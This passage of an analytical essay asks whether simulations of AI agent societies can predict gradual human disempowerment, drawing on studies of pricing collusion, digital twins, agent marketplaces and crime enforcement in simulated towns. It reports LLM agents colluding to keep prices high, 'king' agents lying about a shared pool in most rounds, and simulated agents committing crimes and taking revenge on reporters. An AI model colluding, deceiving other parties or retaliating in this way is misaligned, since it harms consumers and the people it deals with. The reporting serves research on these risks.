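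In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

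The same formula can describe a simulation and a real country:

- P is a probability in the simulation, and P* is the corresponding probability in the target.
- y is the outcome, which here is that people lose their effective say over a decision.
- x is the suspected cause, here delegation of the decision to AI agents. Writing do(x) means that someone imposes delegation from outside, as an experimenter does, so the result doesn't depend on which places would have chosen to delegate.
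- z is a condition that alters the effect and may be more common in one system than in the other. Here it is whether enforcement of the rules works.
- The vertical bar means "given", and Σz means that the calculation is done for each value of z and the results are added together.

Suppose that, after delegation, people in a simulation lose their say in 80% of cases without working enforcement and in 20% of cases with it. If enforcement works in only 10% of the simulated cases, the overall rate of loss is

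0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

Now suppose that enforcement works in 90% of cases in a real country. The formula gives

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

These numbers are invented, but they show how a simulation can work correctly and still be badly misleading. Anyone who applied its headline figure to the country would be off by 48 percentage points. To say how much of the 26% is due to delegation, researchers would also need the rate of loss without delegation, adjusted in the same way.

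Many agent societies have no working enforcement at all. In that case the simulation supplies the 80% but not the 20%, and the second part of the sum is missing. The rate of loss with enforcement could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the answer for the country lies anywhere between

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 0% = 8%

and

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 100% = 98%

The range is 90 points wide because 90% of cases in the country are of a kind that never occurred in the simulation. A thousand more runs without enforcement would make the 80% estimate more precise but would barely narrow the range. Running the simulation with enforcement, as some experimenters now do, would narrow it much more.

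The formula corrects only for differences in how common a condition is. Khosrowi also identifies differences in how strongly a condition acts and in whether the causal links exist at all. Extra lessons might help pupils in one school and harm them in another, where classmates look down on those who attend. Knowing how many pupils attend in each school would then not be enough to carry the finding over. Enforcement can differ in the same way. Software in a simulation might instantly block a forbidden action, while in a country an inspector might open a case a year later and the company might appeal. Both count as working enforcement, but there is no reason to expect the same 20% from both.

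Researchers may also measure the wrong condition. Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that nobody in either city recorded people's ages, only their language skills, which tend to vary with age. If the only difference is that New Yorkers acquire those skills earlier, the finding needs no correction, and weighting by language skill introduces an error. Counting the laws that protect citizens could be a similar mistake if the outcome depends on whether courts apply them.

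### When delegation changes the institutions

There is a harder problem. The formula assumes that the treatment doesn't affect z. A trial can't change anyone's age, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, delegation to AI erodes the institutions that protect people's influence. Enforcement is then one of the steps through which delegation does its harm. For this case, Pearl and Bareinboim give a different rule:

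P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P*(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x))

The last term is now the chance that enforcement works after delegation. Suppose the rates of loss remain 80% and 20%, but delegation reduces the share of cases with working enforcement from 90% to 30%. The answer becomes

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

Someone who used today's 90% would predict 26%. So a researcher can measure a country's present institutions accurately and still be too optimistic.

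The new share is hard to estimate. Pearl and Bareinboim show that, under some further assumptions, researchers can replace the last term with P*(z | x), the share with working enforcement in places that have already delegated. They would need to observe enough such places and assume that nothing else affects both delegation and enforcement. If poor states delegate first because they can't afford staff, and also have weak courts because they can't afford judges, delegation and weak enforcement would occur together without either causing the other.

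Steel discusses changes of this kind as interventions that alter a system's structure, and one of the examples Trott quotes closely resembles gradual disempowerment. A government irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained, including poor villagers who lived on wages. But with two crops, each harvest had to be fast, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers, so wages fell. The landowners had also held feasts, paid bonuses and eased rents after bad harvests, partly to secure workers for later. Those customs declined too once the landowners no longer needed the workers. A study of the village after its first good year would have correctly found that irrigation helped the poor, but that finding would have been little help in predicting what followed.

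The diagrams behind these formulas do not allow feedback loops, yet y also affects z if people who lose influence can no longer defend the courts. Researchers can handle such a loop by treating each year's enforcement and each year's influence as separate variables. But they then need a transferable estimate for every link between one year and the next, and an error in the first year affects every later year.

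### Pricing programs, from simulation to petrol stations

Research on pricing software is one of the few areas in which a simulated finding about autonomous programs came first and field evidence followed. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. The programs used Q-learning, a method much simpler than a language model. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible price, given the prices that the firms had charged recently. After each round it updated one entry:

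new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives later profit. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate and occasionally picked one at random.

Calvano and colleagues had two such programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, running 1,000 sessions of each experiment. The programs did not communicate and started with no information about the market. Prices typically settled somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. Substantial collusion persisted with three or four firms.

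The punishments matter because high prices alone don't prove collusion. In a 2008 study, Waltman and Kaymak found that simulated firms restricted output, which raises prices, even when the programs running them had no memory and were designed to maximize only immediate profit. Such programs couldn't punish a rival, so Calvano and colleagues suspect the programs had failed to learn the best strategy. A real firm would soon replace software that made this mistake.

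Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier. At ten price changes a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 80 years. Calvano and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept and left the time scale open.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody had published a list of the stations that used it, so the team inferred this from the stations' behaviour, as Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, explain in a 2023 article with the same title. They looked for sudden changes in how often each station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these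 four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the team estimated the effect from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which they took as a sign of whether headquarters was encouraging adoption. Adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. The team's earlier working paper had estimated 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets, so the size of the effect is less certain than the pattern.

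### What the petrol stations do and don't confirm

This comparison was possible because Germany collects detailed data on petrol prices, the gap between price and cost is a meaningful measure in both the simulation and the real market, and stations adopted the software unevenly. Stations without competitors were a particularly useful comparison, because software that merely predicted demand better should have helped them too.

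The researchers could also look for a trace of the mechanism, much as Steel recommends. After all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov consider this somewhat similar to the punishments that sustain collusion. The researchers also faced what is, in Khosrowi's terms, the easier question of explaining an effect that had already appeared.

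The study doesn't prove a link to Calvano and colleagues' mechanism. The study had no data on which software each station used, so there is no evidence that any station ran Q-learning. Vendors describe programs that start with historical data, which would avoid most of the 80 years of trial and error. If several stations in a market bought the same product, it might have coordinated their prices by pooling their data, which would be a different mechanism. An immediate price cut could also result from a simple policy of matching competitors. Clark and Ershov therefore call for a census of pricing software, and say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved.

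Calvano and colleagues' simulated result also depends on the kind of market and program. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning programs in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, most pairs had settled close to the competitive price, but one program kept prices near the maximum when paired with itself. Applying the result to a real market therefore requires knowing how similar the products are and what software the sellers use.

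### Language models that set prices

One of the main reasons to doubt that collusion could occur in practice was that the programs took so long to learn, but language models remove that reason. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed GPT-4 agents in a market almost identical to Calvano and colleagues' and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. The result held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

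The size of the effect depended on the prompt. Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to much higher ones and to total profits close to a monopoly's. To test whether avoiding price wars was one reason for the high prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Avoiding price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, though apparently a modest one.

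Most of these simulated markets contain two identical agents, but real markets may not. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise long-term profit and short-sighted agents to maximise short-term profit.

| Sellers in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
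|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

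These results can go straight into the transport formula, which works for averages as well as for probabilities. Suppose a real economy consists of two-seller markets, half of all sellers use patient agents, and sellers meet at random. A quarter of markets would then have two patient agents, half would have one, and a quarter would have none. The expected price rise is

0.25 × 22% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 0% = 10.5%

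This is less than half of what the experiment with identical patient agents suggests. But z may again depend on x. If firms notice that patient agents earn more, and 90% of firms switch to them, the expected rise is almost 20%. A survey taken when firms first adopted agents would not reveal this.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that their results might explain why German stations' margins rose only where every station had adopted pricing software, since stations using different pricing methods may fail to coordinate. The parallel is loose, because a station without the software may have had a person setting its prices, and nobody knows whether the stations that did adopt it used the same product.

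Prices can also depend on how a firm connects a model to its market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. When agents received a summary and chose, every 25 rounds, how often to charge each possible price, two agents competed prices down. An outside observer would need these details to predict what a given market will do, but firms have little reason to publish them.

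In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues wrote that language models had not been setting prices long enough to produce large-scale public data, although Delta Air Lines had announced that generative AI would help set some of its fares. Regulators might not have to wait for such data. Clark and Ershov suggest that they could test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs that punish price cuts. If a regulator tests the same software with the same settings that a firm uses, it no longer has to assume that the simulated seller resembles the real one, though it still has to assume that the simulated customers and competitors resemble real ones.

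### Looking for similar evidence of disempowerment

Researchers could also look for uneven adoption in government. Some town councils will let AI draft their budgets years before others do, and researchers could check whether spending in those towns becomes less responsive to elections. They would first have to build a measure of citizens' influence, because no public agency records it the way Germany records petrol prices.

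Such a study could find a real loss of influence, but a reassuring result would be harder to interpret. A petrol station's margin depends mostly on its own prices and those of a few neighbours, whereas citizens' influence over their town may also depend on the rest of the country. If a council hands its budget to AI today, the country's courts, newspapers and tax revenue still depend on people, which may protect the town's citizens. They could keep their influence for years and then lose it once AI replaces people elsewhere in the country too.

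## Can AI agents stand in for people, and what changes when real people and goods are involved?

A field study might have to wait years for enough town councils to adopt AI, and it would detect a loss of influence only after it had happened. A simulation can run now, but its value depends on whether the AI agents standing in for citizens respond to losing influence as people would.

### The case for stand-ins

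Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that language models could eventually replace human subjects in some studies, including ones that would be impossible with people. In the largest test they cite, Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 scored 91% on how closely its predictions tracked the real average effects, corrected for measurement error, and members of the public scored 84%. Older models did worse, with GPT-3.5 scoring 82% and two versions of GPT-3 scoring 25% and −9%. But Hewitt and colleagues did not report how GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, the ones scientists would learn most from.

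GPT-4 made these predictions as an outside expert on how people respond to messages. Anthis and colleagues expect this format to work increasingly well compared with role-play, because developers are training models more heavily to be assistants. The format is hard to use in an agent society, though, because simulated citizens have to act in character over many rounds, for example by going on strike, rather than predict what people would do.

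Another result is more relevant to simulated towns. Park, who led the work on Generative Agents, and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and gave each transcript to a model, which then answered survey questions as that person. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so the team compared the agents with participants' own consistency. The agents predicted participants' answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

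Anthis and colleagues name five obstacles to using AI agents as stand-ins for people. The agents are too alike, misrepresent particular groups, and too often give answers that please the user. They may also reach humanlike answers through very unhumanlike processes, and they may fail in situations unlike those in their training data. Anthis and colleagues consider these problems solvable. For now, they recommend using stand-ins for pilot studies and exploration, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. Complete studies without human subjects would have to wait. The hardest of these are trials of large policy changes that nobody could run on people, and a simulation of gradual disempowerment is that kind of study. Researchers could still validate parts of the simulation by testing them individually on people.

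### How faithful is a digital twin?

A digital twin is a model that is given one person's earlier answers and responds to new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions on topics such as their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. These people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

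Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. Peng and colleagues compared the twins with models that knew less about each person:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
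| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model that knows nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model that knows 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A twin with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers already score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. Giving the model the 500 answers made it barely more accurate than giving it only facts such as age, income and party. The answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins rank people, for example by how much they feel in control of their lives. But a correlation of 0.2 is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence. The twins in the table ran on GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none was better overall.

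Part of the contrast with Park and colleagues' 85% comes from what each team measured. Park and colleagues tested their agents on a well-known survey that may have been in the model's training data. They also calculated correlations across the questions that one person answered, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across the people who answered one question. A model that predicts that most people like holidays more than taxes will do well on Park and colleagues' measure, even if it has no information about the person. Scores also depend on the kind of task. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which reviews earlier twins, reports that the interview-based agents scored 0.83 on the survey but only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money.

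### Right about the town, wrong about its citizens

Suppose 60 of a town's 100 citizens want to keep a human in charge of the budget. If researchers give that opinion to 60 stand-ins at random and the opposite opinion to the rest, the simulated vote will match the town's 60–40 split, but on average only 52 stand-ins will agree with the citizen they represent. Giving all 100 stand-ins the majority opinion raises that number to 60 but makes the vote unanimous, so it represents individual citizens more accurately and the town as a whole much less accurately.

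*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that digital twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while giving almost no information about which people differed from the average. It also found that strong information about individuals didn't guarantee a correct average. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) adds that even when models match people on average, replacing people with models may change the differences between subgroups or the conclusions of a study.

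AI agents that match people only on average might be enough to simulate a referendum, but they are not enough to simulate a strike, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows. Suppose each of 100 workers will join a strike once a certain number of others have joined. One worker needs no others, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first worker walks out, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are on strike. On average, these workers need 49.5 others. If we replace them with 100 AI agents that each need 50 others, the average hardly changes, but nobody walks out because nobody is willing to go first.

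Current stand-ins have this fault to some degree. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training, which rewards a model for producing likely text and so favours common views over rare ones. The paper describes a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 agents often chose 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose the numbers in between much less often than people.

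Many researchers don't check for this. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential or recent studies and found that 14 compared their agents' average behaviour with some kind of evidence about people. Nine looked at how much the agents varied, and most of these found less variety than among people. When variety is low, Wu and colleagues advise researchers to claim only qualitative, group-level patterns. By that standard, a simulated factory might support the claim that strikes spread through imitation, but not an estimate of how many workers would join one.

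Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, warn that interaction between agents may amplify small shared biases or draw the whole population towards an artificial consensus. They consider language-model agents valuable in training games and, with safeguards, for exploring hypotheses, but find no support for using them to make precise forecasts. They also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes poorly tested behaviour look credible. For example, a carefully modelled tax system could lead the builders of a simulated town to trust its results even though nobody had checked how its citizens react to losing their jobs.

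### Kings, peasants and a shared pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one player more power than the others in a game taken from a laboratory experiment with people. Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran that experiment in 2011, testing groups of four with and without a dominant player. The newer study also builds on GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which agents with equal powers shared resources such as a fishery or a pasture, and it keeps GovSim's limit of twelve rounds. Only a small fraction of models in GovSim kept the resource from running out, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

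The four agents share a pool of $120. In each round, an ordinary player can take up to $30, in steps of $3, and earns

payoff = amount taken / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4

Taking $3 therefore pays a player $1 but lowers everyone's share of the pool by 75 cents, so the player gains 25 cents and the other three lose $2.25 between them. Whatever remains in the pool then doubles, up to the original $120, so the group can take $60 per round indefinitely. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

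The study ran eleven models through four versions of the game, five times each. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

| Version | Powers of the dominant agent | Average fall in survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | None | – |
| Boss | Moves last and sees what the others took, but can take only $30 | 34.5% |
| King | Moves last and can take everything that is left | 72.7% |
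| King who can lie | Also announces the size of the pool before the others choose | 87.3% |

Across the six models with detailed results, kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly by understating the size of the pool. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to cause the collapses, since two models behaved almost identically when the experimenter renamed the players Agent D and Agent A. A high survival rate can also hide how much money a king takes. In one run, a GPT-4o king took about $15 per round until the eleventh and then about $75 in the last, explaining that there was no longer any future to protect.

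The comparison with people covers only the first round, because Cox and colleagues' human groups played only once. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, the 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o kings took $17.40, GPT-5 kings $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini kings $72.60. On these figures, GPT-4o is a very good stand-in for a human king.

However, this match may come from a mistake. The same comparison lists human peasants as leaving $13.41 in the pool, which is impossible because three peasants who can take at most $30 each always leave at least $30. The models' peasant figures make sense only as the amount each peasant left untouched out of a personal $30. If Cox and colleagues recorded their kings' choices in the same way, the $18.16 is what the kings took on top of $30. Human kings would then have taken about $48, and GPT-4o would be far more restrained.

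Even with correct figures, the experiment is more informative about how agents use power than about how people respond to losing it. Peasants can only take more or take less. They can't talk to one another, punish the king or form a coalition, and the study lists these omissions among its limitations.

### Which human responses matter most?

Gradual disempowerment depends on what people do as their influence declines. To reverse it, they have to notice the loss, mind it, refuse to go along with it, organise, and vote for someone who will undo it. The evidence gives some reason to doubt that AI agents can stand in for people at any of these steps.

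AI stand-ins may notice more than the people they represent. On questions with a correct answer, Peng and colleagues' twins tended to show perfect knowledge, even though their human counterparts did not. A simulated citizen might therefore recognize the effects of a complicated tax change that most real citizens would miss.

AI agents may also show too little resentment. The twins were more trusting than the people they represented, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less bothered by advertising that tracks people online. Resentment also has to build up over time, which is hard to simulate because an agent must keep its character and yet change believably with experience. In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) imagine Stony, a cautious traditionalist who suddenly adopts a new technology because a friend mentions a good experience that Stony supposedly witnessed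 but doesn't remember. If an AI adviser won over simulated citizens that easily, it would be hard to tell whether it had persuaded them or they had failed to stay in character. Stronger instructions to stay in character might prevent this, but could also stop a contented citizen from ever becoming angry.

Refusal goes against what developers train models to do. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 trusted others more than people do, and even more when told that it needed to. Organising depends on the few people willing to go first, and low variety among agents tends to remove them. As for voting, the twins' answers correlated less well with people's on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views, among whom a movement against AI could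 well begin.

The twins were also more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for healthcare and to support government regulation of fees, so a simulated electorate might regulate AI companies sooner than a real one. Researchers therefore can't correct for the twins' errors by assuming that real citizens would always resist more than simulated ones.

### A market with real owners

Noticing a loss is probably the easiest of these responses to test on real people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a small experiment that did so. For one week in December 2025, the company ran a market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised,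 haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without asking the employees for approval.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants didn't learn which one until they had completed a survey about all four, so they had some reason to take every result seriously. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in and exchanged their goods.

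In the two mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic also compared prices for items that sold in more than one market. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, the same owner sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

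Anthropic assigned the models at random, so better goods or more determined owners can't easily explain the difference in the number of deals. The price gaps are slightly less certain because the deals themselves weren't assigned at random, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better.

The survey showed almost no sign of these differences. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for those by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the goods and money they ended up with under Opus, and 11 preferred what they ended up with under Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents were worse off and did not seem to notice.

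That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference for the better agent. An average fairness rating near the middle can also result from a mix of deals that seemed unfair to the buyer and deals that seemed unfair to the seller. And a few dollars may not have mattered to people who were trading things they no longer wanted.

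Owners' instructions seemed to matter less than the choice of model. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard sold their goods for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for those prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. If this held more widely, people would have little influence over a deal beyond choosing an agent and naming a price. However, Anthropic notes that an earlier study of negotiating agents found that owners' prompts did affect results.

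### What the owners and their goods add

In Smith's laboratory markets, the experimenter decided what each token was worth to each buyer. At Anthropic, the values came from people who owned the goods or wanted them, and the agents had to infer those values from a short interview, so it was possible to see an agent misunderstand its owner. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already had. Anthropic was impressed by how well the agent had inferred the employee's taste, but doubted that a person would have bought the same board twice. An experiment that replaced the employee with a list of preferences in a prompt might have given the purchase a perfect score.

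Real owners can also judge the result. A stand-in could fill in the same fairness survey, but given the twins' unusual knowledge, it might spot an underpriced bike that its human counterpart would miss. Researchers could test this by building twins of the 69 employees and comparing the twins' ratings with the employees' own. Among the actual participants, 46% were willing to pay for such a service, which suggests that people may readily hand over this kind of decision.

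But an office market in which each person had $100 leaves out most of what gives people influence in an economy. Nobody's wages or home depended on the outcome, and no company was competing for the participants' money. The participants were colleagues who would meet again, and some asked their agents to be kind for that reason. They had volunteered, and Anthropic suspects they were unusually willing to let AI play a large part in their lives. They couldn't intervene during the trading, even to take back control after a bad deal. A week was also too short to show whether small losses accumulate, or whether people with weaker agents eventually switch to better ones.

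Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff. The company sells both models and charges more for Opus, so the finding that a better model gets better deals is commercially useful to it. It also published the less flattering conclusion that customers might not notice when they lose out. Another team could check the results by repeating the experiment with agents from several companies and participants who work for none of them.

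In Project Deal, every dollar that a Haiku user lost in a bad bargain went to another employee. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of inequality between owners of AI than a test of people in general losing influence, although such inequality could contribute to that loss.

### An agent for every villager

An experiment in California in June 2026 lasted longer and gave agents some say in public decisions. It took place at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village where several hundred people, many of them from the technology industry, live together for up to a month. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers' own account, describes 239 personal agents that answered questions about the schedule, booked events and looked for people their owners might like to meet.

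The agents' owners kept the final decision on introductions. The agents identified 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them, and 147 led to a conversation. When both agents agreed to a match, they had typically negotiated for about five seconds. Their owners typically took another 20 hours to say yes. About twenty residents wrote their own rules for how their agents should negotiate, although nobody had suggested it.

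The owners had less control over the village's money. Residents created 82 "Sims", personas with written values and a speaking style, to divide $10,000 among 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim estimated how much good each proposal would do at different funding levels, and a program combined the estimates to award $1,000. The money went to projects such as filament for 3D printers, a sauna and a study of trauma. The owners did not confirm the result before it became official. One reported that their Sim had voted much as they would have, and another corrected a vote.

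Cosmos Institute concludes from this that people with such representatives may have more say in more decisions while reading fewer proposals, hearing fewer opposing arguments and changing their minds less often. They could keep their votes but gradually lose the habit of forming the opinions behind them, which is close to the concern about gradual disempowerment. Agents in the village working for different people also used up a shared supply of computing credits, a problem that no single owner had caused.

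Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) published several predictions, including that people would hand over logistics to agents faster than relationships, and that agents would broaden participation in decisions more than they deepened it. The later account gives counts and anecdotes but does not test these predictions, and there was no similar village without agents for comparison. The residents were also enthusiasts, some of whom spent the month building new tools for their agents, so they are a poor guide to how reluctant users would behave.

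For the next village, the organisers want to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents whose owners must approve the result, and a mixture of the two. The funding rounds would suit this comparison. If owners filled in the same ballots as their Sims without first seeing how the Sims had voted, researchers could measure how far the Sims' choices departed from their owners'. Repeating this every week would also show whether any growing agreement came from Sims learning about their owners or from owners adopting their Sims' views.

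## How much depends on the missing laws, capital and time?

The villagers in California kept their homes and savings while their agents negotiated, and they could have gone to court over a serious wrong. Agents in a simulated town usually have no court and own nothing that earns an income. Their town also lasts days or weeks, while people might lose influence over decades. Any of these differences could change the result of a simulation, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

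### Enforcing the rules of a rebuilt town

Emergence World had a constitution, a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but reports had no effect. *Guardrails Between Agents*, by David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin of CoordX, examines what changes when something enforces the rules. Emergence AI had not released its software, so they built their own version of the town from the published prompts, profiles, constitution and logs. It had ten agents and 39 tools, and each run covered two or three simulated days. They used only a Grok model, because the original Grok town had been the most violent, and adjusted the rules in pilot runs until their agents behaved similarly. They then ran 79 main simulations in four studies.

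One study compared ways of dealing with crime. In some runs, crimes had no consequences. In others, victims and witnesses could report a crime at the police station, and a proven report cost the offender influence points, which determined its pay. Proof depended either on witnesses or on a signed record of every action. Witnesses succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes, which is 30% of the time for assault and 6.5% for arson. The signed record proved every report that matched a real crime. In a further set of runs, the software simply refused to carry out crimes. Each row below covers five runs of three simulated days:

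| Institution | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, proof by witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, proof by signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result of zero crimes under prevention was certain in advance, because an agent can't commit a crime that the software blocks. It shows that the software worked, and the researchers have some commercial interest in that finding. Two of them designed the system of signed records, and all three designed the rules used to block the crimes. They limited the effect of this interest by registering each study beforehand, reporting every run and publishing their data. They also acknowledge that simpler software could have prevented these crimes just as well.

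The results for punishment are more informative. Total crime was higher with punishment than without it, but one agent accounts for the difference. Anchor, a mediator instructed to create conflict in its role description, committed about 90% of the crimes in the study. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when offenders could be punished, and fewest when proof was certain. Punishment may therefore have deterred most of the population but not Anchor, which treated a report in its reasoning as more conflict rather than something to avoid. Offenders also took revenge, committing 61 crimes against agents who had reported them.

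Few victims had walked to the police station to report crimes, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran another study in which agents could file reports from anywhere, and agents then reported about a third of crimes. Witnesses proved 42% of reports. The signed record proved 92%, and the other 8% matched no crime. Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments. Half the time, a punished agent committed its next crime within about one simulated hour, or one turn. Crimes averaged 15 per simulated day with witnesses and 12 with the record, compared with 13 in the earlier runs without enforcement.

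Agents still gained more from crime than they could expect to lose, so these results don't show that AI agents ignore punishment in general. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 influence points by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected loss was only about 69 points. Even a perfectly calculating agent would have kept committing the crime until victims reported more than 38% of cases. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite other experiments in which punishment had some effect. In one, agents chose crime less often when they expected harsher punishment, although each agent made only a single decision.

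The amount of crime varied widely between runs with identical rules. With punishment and a signed record, the five runs had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. The corresponding runs with witnesses had 21, 68, 46, 67 and 65. Crime was nearly six times as high with the signed record in the first pair of runs and 97% lower in the last, so if a team had made only one pair, its conclusion about better proof would have depended on which pair it was. The researchers made only three to five runs of each kind, so they are right to avoid statistical tests. Their agents also knew from their prompts how reliable proof was, so any reduction in crime could come from that statement as well as from the punishments.

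Lee and colleagues cite a study of simulated markets in which only strict enforcement by an institution curbed collusion. A simulation without enforcement can therefore give a poor estimate for a country that has it, as the transport formula showed.

However, laws against specific acts would mostly not prevent gradual disempowerment. A town council that approves every budget its AI drafts commits no crime, and no software would block the vote. Elections, courts and the power to tax could protect the town's citizens by letting them reverse the change. Emergence World had votes, but the rebuilt town's enforcement experiments tested only whether agents could punch, intimidate, rob and burn.

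### Do institutions correct the loss or cause it?

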